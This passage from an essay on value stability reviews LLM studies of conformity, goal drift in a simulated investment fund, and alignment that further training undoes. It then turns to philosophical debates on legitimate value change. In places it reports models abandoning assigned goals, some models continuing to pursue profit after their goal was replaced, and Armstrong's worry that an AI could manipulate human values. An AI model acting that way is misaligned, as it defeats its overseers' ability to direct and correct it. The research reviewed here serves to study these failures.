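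Models also resisted pressure to drop a core value they had endorsed, but easily adopted one they had rejected. This difference may simply reflect the models' usual answers. If a model would normally say that it values green energy, moving from no to yes only returns it to that answer.

Models from different companies also differ greatly in how often they change their answers. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation* reports an experiment in which models discussed who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. GPT-4.1 revised 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of its verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised 28 to 41 per cent. A model may revise its verdict because it gave in or because it heard a better argument, so these rates alone don't show which model's values are firmer.

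### Long conversations and inherited drift

Values have seemed very steady in simulated societies. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B the profiles of about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey. The simulated people discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the cost of university. After each conversation, the program stored a summary of it and of how it might have affected the person's values. Only 2 to 7 per cent of the simulated people drifted substantially from their initial values.

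But from the start, about half the personas failed to express the values the researchers had assigned them. Their later steadiness may therefore come from the model rather than the persona. The measure was also coarse, since it rated each persona as low, medium or high on just two dimensions. The study included about 4,000 conversations, and each persona took part in no more than seven on average, so the study could have missed slower change.

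In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested more specifically whether models keep to a goal that someone has assigned them. They told models to maximise the profits of an imaginary fund, then sent news and messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. They scored drift from 0, with the whole budget in profitable stocks, to 1, with all of it in environmental ones. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 rounds, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted.

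The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Given its record of past decisions, Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but across all the tests only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The earlier tests, in which the models withstood messages urging them to abandon the goal, had missed their weakness to a history in which they appeared to have abandoned it already.

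Some of the drift was incomplete correction. In a related test, several models used new money to buy the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. They seem to have identified the goal but carried it out badly, much as a person may hold a value but fail to act on it.

Resisting change can also be a mistake. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the profit goal with an environmental one halfway through. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. If researchers tested only whether models could be made to abandon their original goal, they would count this persistence as a strength.

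### What further training can change

A model can resist every prompt that researchers try and still change after a little more training, because training alters the model's parameters and prompts don't. Suppose its rating of honesty is 9 − 0.1*p*, where *p* is the pressure in the prompt from 0 to 10. The most extreme prompt lowers the rating only to 8. But if further training replaces the 9 with a 3, the rating will be between 2 and 3 whatever the prompt, and prompts meant to raise it will have just as little effect. Similarly, Miriam could withstand any argument against her devotion to Leo and still lose it if someone secretly gave her the pill.

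For the same reason, a model's return to its old answer in a new conversation doesn't show that it held that answer firmly. Unless a program has stored a record of the earlier conversation, the model starts the new one with no trace of whatever changed its answer. A person who returns to an old value after a month does so while remembering that month.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a value can hold steady under prompts and still shift under training. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two small models, prompts moved the score for power by only 0.165, the smallest shift of any value, while training on example answers moved it by 0.835. Still, values that shifted more under prompts tended to shift more under training, with correlations across the ten values of 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the model and training method. Some of this may be due to how the values were measured, because the scores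 for power and stimulation move in large steps, which suggests that they rest on very few questions.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment training might be easy to undo because it uses far less data than pretraining, in which a model first learns from an enormous amount of text. They argue that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining. They derive this by treating a model as a way of compressing its training data. When the model is trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

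The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data together, whereas developers usually train on one dataset after another. Ji and colleagues also ran experiments, in which performance fell quickly until the model had returned to its pretrained behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

They add that models with more alignment training return to their pretrained behaviour faster, an effect they call rebound. This faster return may not leave them behaving worse than models with less alignment training. Suppose two models score 0.9 and 0.7 for good behaviour, and each round of contrary training halves the gap between a model's score and its pretrained level of 0.1. After one round they score 0.5 and 0.4. The better-aligned model has lost more, but it is still ahead and will stay ahead. Extra alignment training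 would be harmful only if that model fell below the other.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory by proposing that the training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted are the most likely to return it to its pretrained behaviour. If so, how well a value survives depends on the content of the new examples as well as their number.

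The content of alignment training also affects how widely it works. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test that used fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

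Some alignment training may therefore change a model's behaviour only in situations like those it trained on. Such a model could look very steady if researchers tested it only in those situations.

A value that carries over to new situations may still be lost when the model is later trained for something else. To test both properties, researchers could teach the same value to two copies of a model, one through advice and explanations and the other through examples resembling the test. They could then train both copies on an unrelated task, such as writing code, and measure the value again in situations that neither had seen.

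## When should a value resist change?

People can hold a cruel value as firmly as a kind one, so firmness alone isn't admirable. They judge whether a value is good by using the values they already have. A bigot who tried to keep his good values and let his bad ones change would therefore protect his contempt as carefully as an honest person protects her honesty. It would help to have reasons for resisting or accepting a change that don't depend on first agreeing which values are right.

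### The case for resistance

Someone who cares about a thing now seems to have a reason to stop themselves from ceasing to care. The argument runs as follows:

1. I care about something, such as whether poor families have enough to eat.
2. What I do in future will affect it.
3. If I stop caring, I will probably do less for it.
4. I have reason to do what helps the things I care about.
5. So I have reason to prevent myself from ceasing to care, or to make sure that I go on helping even if I do.

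The argument rests on the needs of the families, who will be just as hungry after I lose interest, and doesn't assume that my present self matters more than my future self. It is therefore stronger for someone who will control a fortune than for someone whose help makes little difference.

The third premise can fail, as it does for the father in Mele's example, who can help his children only by giving up his devotion to them. The fourth premise gives one reason to resist change among others, and the disadvantages of resisting might outweigh it. Bratman points out that constant reconsideration wastes time and makes people unreliable. This adds some support for resistance, but it only counts against changing one's mind too often.

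A bigger limitation is that the argument works for any value. A landlord who cares only about high rents has the same reason to guard against pity for tenants. And if my values do change, my later self can use the argument to resist changing back. The premises don't settle which self's values should prevail.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) describes a well-known case of a person trying to protect his values from his future self. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her,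 "I want you to think that I cease to exist".

In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, someone who has been promised something can release the person who made the promise, unless something clouds their judgment, as when a smoker who made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes pleads for one. But the husband is calm and thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel she must refuse, because she made her promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

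This draws on Parfit's view that being the same person over time consists in continuity of body and mind, including links of memory, character and intention, which can vary in strength. When these links are weak, he says, we can describe a life as a series of selves, much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that the young man has no right to bind his later self. Parfit accepts that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the older man is a different self, the young man is giving away someone else's inheritance. If he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. The plan works only if he counts as the same self when the young man gives away the land and as a different one when he asks for it back.

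Beck adds that the wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may have lapsed. She might even count as her husband's widow by Parfit's reasoning. He has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to all of him, not just to the socialist.

Even if he is one person throughout, his younger and older selves disagree about the land, and we still have to decide whose values should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. To use invented numbers, suppose the young man rates giving away the land at +10 and holds that view for 5 years, while the older man rates it at −6 for 30 years. With equal weights, the total is +4 and the peasants get the land. If we weight each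 view by how long he holds it, the total is 50 − 180 = −130 and he keeps the land. The answer depends on the weights, and the two selves would choose different ones.

Readers who side with the young man may simply like his ideals. Beck quotes the 1984 version of the story, in which the young man calls the older one his "corrupted later self", making it even harder to stay neutral. Suppose a young landowner despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything. At forty-five he gets to know some of them, feels ashamed of his contempt, and asks her to let him give them a field. Few people would want her to refuse. We may just be favouring the values we share, but how each man changed may also matter. The landowner learned something about the peasants, while Parfit's man may only have grown comfortable.

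### Why values need room to change

People could not get through life with the values they started with, according to Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have never considered and have no view about. They can form a view only by changing their values in some way. Ammann distinguishes three ways:

- In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one. Anna used to eat meat, then came to believe that animals matter morally and became a vegetarian.
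- In value development, a person gains a value without losing any. Bob still values courage and comes to value compassion too.
- In value refinement, a person makes a value more precise. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

A sceptic could reply that Bob and Clara have only filled in the details of values they already had. On this view, Clara always cared about not deceiving people but hadn't worked out what that involved. Ammann answers with the example of a child who hates violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace. If either could happen, depending on what the child experiences, then the early hatred of violence didn't contain the later value.

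Another reply is that only superficial values change, while the fundamental ones they serve stay fixed. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest in the box when the chocolates are gone, but will like chocolate as much as before. Perhaps Garry, who has come to love poetry, has likewise only found a new source of pleasure. We could test this by offering Garry a pill that gives the same pleasure without the poems. If he would rather keep reading, poetry has become more than a means to pleasure for him.

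Ammann argues convincingly for developing and refining values, but new situations don't usually require people to replace their values. Clara can extend her idea of honesty without caring less about telling the truth. The nobleman could accept everything Ammann says about novelty and still object to losing his concern for the peasants.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong goes further and argues that many human values are underdefined, so there may be no fact about what a person really values on some questions. If someone wants one thing when drunk and another when sober, Armstrong points out that deciding which reveals their true values is itself a choice, which people will probably make when sober. Chance events often settle such questions, so anyone who controls those events can manipulate the result. Armstrong particularly worries that a powerful AI system might manipulate the values it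 is supposed to satisfy.

If Armstrong is right, resisting change sometimes protects little, because the person has no settled view. But unsettled values are also the easiest for other people to shape. Armstrong adds that a value someone acquired by accident can become a core part of their identity once others attack it. A person may therefore fiercely defend a value when they could just as easily have come to defend its opposite.

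### Choosing to become someone else

Some experiences change what people care about in ways they can't foresee. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes their core preferences. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire, which friends who have done it say is wonderful, but they are judging it as vampires. Her main real example is having a first child. A couple who enjoy their freedom can't simply ask whether parenthood would suit them, because becoming parents may change how much they care about freedom.

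Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that people know so little about a transformative experience before they have it. Someone who helped raise a much younger brother already knows a lot about caring for a child. People can also proceed in steps, as when a couple live together before they marry. Still, *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences happen gradually and that some are harmful, so taking small steps doesn't guarantee that people will notice how they are changing.

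L. A. Paul's argument weakens the case for resistance only when the choice depends on what the new life would be like. The nobleman cares whether the peasants have land, and he can predict that they will have none if he keeps his, even without knowing how it feels to be a landlord.

Agnes Callard, another American philosopher, thinks people can deliberately work towards values they don't yet have, which she calls aspiration. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. They know they are missing something, but they can't yet say what. Callard says such a person acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason based on a partial grasp of something good.

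Callard also faces a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from my old values, I am only working out what I already cared about. If it doesn't, the change happens to me and is not something I do. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, answers that the authority belongs to the later self. The student's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover they are trying to become. The nobleman and the student both expect their values to change, but the nobleman dreads his later self, while the student looks up to theirs.

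*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to take part in them. Most people who take up classical music probably enjoy some of it already. If so, their old values explain more of the change than Callard allows. Admiring a future self also doesn't make that self worth becoming. A recruit in the dishonest office could aspire to be as ruthless as the top salesman and work hard to become so.

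### What makes a change legitimate?

Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it came about, whatever the new values are. Someone who sets out to appreciate jazz and keeps going to concerts until they love it has changed legitimately, but someone whom a cult manipulates and drugs into loving jazz has not. Ammann thinks a change is more legitimate the more the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A person who comes to love jazz because a video site keeps recommending it falls somewhere in between.

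This suggests several possible tests. The table shows what each implies about four ways in which values change.

| Test | Education | Propaganda | Brain injury | Gradual conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person endorsed the change beforehand | Often fails | Usually fails | Fails | Each step may pass, though the whole would fail |
| The person endorses it afterwards | Usually passes | Passes if the propaganda works | May pass | Usually passes |
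| The process was open to reasons | Depends on the teaching | Usually fails | Fails | Mostly fails |
| The person was free to turn back | Often fails | May pass | Usually fails | Usually passes |

Requiring **endorsement beforehand** is too strict for education. A six-year-old can't approve in advance of caring about history, because they don't yet know what history is. The test also allows some changes it should rule out. A man who asks an extremist group to make him more zealous has endorsed the change, even if the group then lies to him for a year.

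**Endorsement afterwards** is too lenient a test, since successful propaganda leaves people glad they believe it. Mele's Beth approved of the values the brainwashers gave her. Looking inward won't solve this, because people use a value when judging whether to keep it. I could ask what someone without the value would think, but as Callard points out, I am not that person, so I needn't accept the answer.

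**Openness to reasons** explains the difference between a good history lesson and a rally, but not every acceptable change involves reasons. Small children learn to share by copying others and receiving praise. A drug that relieves depression may make someone care about their friends again without giving them a reason to. Propaganda can also offer reasons, all of them true. A newspaper that reports every crime by immigrants and none by anyone else gives its readers reasons but controls which ones they see.

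A test based on **freedom to turn back** would count against learning to read and having a child, because no one can undo either. That freedom also does little good if the change removes the wish to turn back. Paul, the recruit who came to lie without discomfort, could have resigned on any day of that month, but by the time he had changed enough to alarm his old self, he no longer saw a reason to leave.

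Openness to reasons works best as a test of the whole process rather than of each step. We can ask whether the process would have produced the opposite value just as easily. If Paul's colleagues had been scrupulous, he would probably have picked up their honesty just as easily, so his change had little to do with the merits of lying. The crime reporting would work just as well against any other group the editor chose. A good teacher would find it harder to make pupils value cruelty, as long as they could ask questions and read other books.

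Early childhood remains a problem, because parents can pass on almost any value before a child can question it. Perhaps the most we can ask of an upbringing is that it leaves the child able to question those values later. A sixteen-year-old in a strict sect might sincerely endorse its values and be able to recite arguments for them. But if she has never been allowed to hear a serious objection, or would lose her whole family by accepting one, her sincerity is poor evidence that the values deserve to last.

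Universities can fail in milder ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports philosopher Jennifer Morton's concern that students may enter elite institutions with no wish to protect the elite and leave with an interest in doing so. Their friendships and job prospects may have changed them even if their seminars were open to every argument.

Even when a change is plainly illegitimate, the old values don't automatically take priority. The encyclopedia discusses people with dementia whose present wishes conflict with instructions they wrote earlier. Suppose a woman refused life-prolonging treatment in advance, but now enjoys her days and wants to live. No reason persuaded her to change, and she can't reverse the change. Letting her die because her earlier self would have preferred it would still seem harsh. How a value arose matters to whether someone should have prevented it, but a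 person who now has the value also deserves consideration.

### When a number replaces a value

People can also lose a value by adopting something meant to help them pursue it. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, on a long European holiday with friends. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because their fitness trackers showed they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

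He calls this value capture. It happens when someone with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate their decisions even though they haven't adapted it to their own life. He draws another example from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking American law schools, applicants often had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

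Value capture is a hard case for tests based on consent. People buy fitness trackers because they want the numbers to motivate them, and they can stop wearing the trackers at any time. Nguyen doesn't object to using a number as a stand-in for a richer goal. Someone might count steps for three months, then ask whether they feel healthier and stop counting if they don't. That person is still judging the number by the richer goal. Capture begins when they no longer ask whether they feel healthier, or ask only whether their step count has gone up.

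A captured value may look stronger than the one it replaced. A step count is clear, comes to mind easily and means the same thing every day, whereas a person's idea of health is vague and changes as they age. The change that makes a value worse can therefore also make it more stable. A questionnaire may not detect this change. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still says they value truth and understanding, but uses citation counts to judge whether a paper has served those values.

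Nguyen's definition may be too broad. A new nurse who adopts a hospital's handwashing rule exactly as written lets an outside standard dominate part of their work, and this makes patients safer. Nguyen accepts that capture is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks. It seems most likely to be worthwhile when the simple standard leaves out little that matters.

People can recover from capture. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts how Nguyen himself came to measure success in philosophy by journal rankings, although nobody told him to. After ten years he was so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession. Instead he ignored the rankings and wrote about what made him curious. His boredom was useful because it came from the old value, which the rankings had pushed aside but not destroyed.

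### Should effective altruists let their values drift?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Many of them worry about value drift, by which they usually mean losing their commitment to helping others effectively. They have more reason to worry than most people because many plan to do most of their good decades from now.

Marisa interviewed eighteen effective altruists about value drift for an undergraduate thesis. Three said they had drifted away from the movement's values, though none had left. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and moving away from a city with an active group. Nine thought they were unlikely to drift. Two said their own risk was probably close to the average, which earlier estimates put at about 40 to 50 per cent over five years.

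If that average applied to all eighteen, seven to nine would drift within five years. But these were unusually committed members. Marisa asked participants to suggest people who had withdrawn or left, and only two of them agreed to an interview, and both were still substantially involved. People can also leave a movement without losing its values. A new parent who stops donating may care about poverty as much as ever but have less money.

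Fifteen participants said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost touch with the community in some way. If moving to another city is enough to end a commitment, the change has little to do with reasons, so there is a case for resisting it. But a commitment that lasts only because someone lives among effective altruists also has little to do with reasons. Surrounding oneself with like-minded people would preserve a mistaken value just as well as a sound one. Marisa warns against groupthink and recommends spending time with people who want to do good, whether or not they belong to the movement.

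Members bind themselves in several ways. Some put money into donor-advised funds, which can give it only to charity. Some publicly pledge to give away a tenth of their income, and some build skills useful mainly in charitable work. Others write letters reminding their future selves why they cared.

The fund restricts what a later self can do with the money but leaves them free to change their mind about everything else. It also avoids Beck's objection to the nobleman, since the donor gives away money they have already earned. A lifelong pledge is harder to defend because it commits income that a later self will have to work for. Measures that act on the value itself need more care. Practising answers to objections, as in the inoculation experiments, could make someone better at defending a commitment even if the objections are sound.

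Some people would let values drift. They argue that effective altruists acquired their values because of their circumstances, so they have no reason to cling to those values when their circumstances change. They add that most people would be troubled to see racists arranging their lives to stay racist despite contrary evidence.

The argument from origins would count against too many values. Circumstances also caused people to oppose torture, and that is no reason to stop opposing it. The comparison with racists is better, but racists are troubling because they avoid the evidence. The comparison therefore gives effective altruists a reason to keep listening to critics, but not to give up a commitment because they are tired or have moved house.

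Drift can also be an improvement. One participant told Marisa they were glad to have drifted, because they had come to value "my health and my sanity a lot more". Marisa assumes for the research that it is better for people to keep the movement's values, but is highly uncertain about this, since people are poor judges of their own morality.

One suggestion in the debate is that people allow for that uncertainty by listing, in the letter to their future selves, which kinds of change they would accept. They might welcome a change that came from learning more about ethics, for example, and reject one that came only from having richer friends. This would let them approve a kind of process in advance without having to foresee the result. If the nobleman had given his wife such a list, she would have had to find out why he wanted the land back before she refused.
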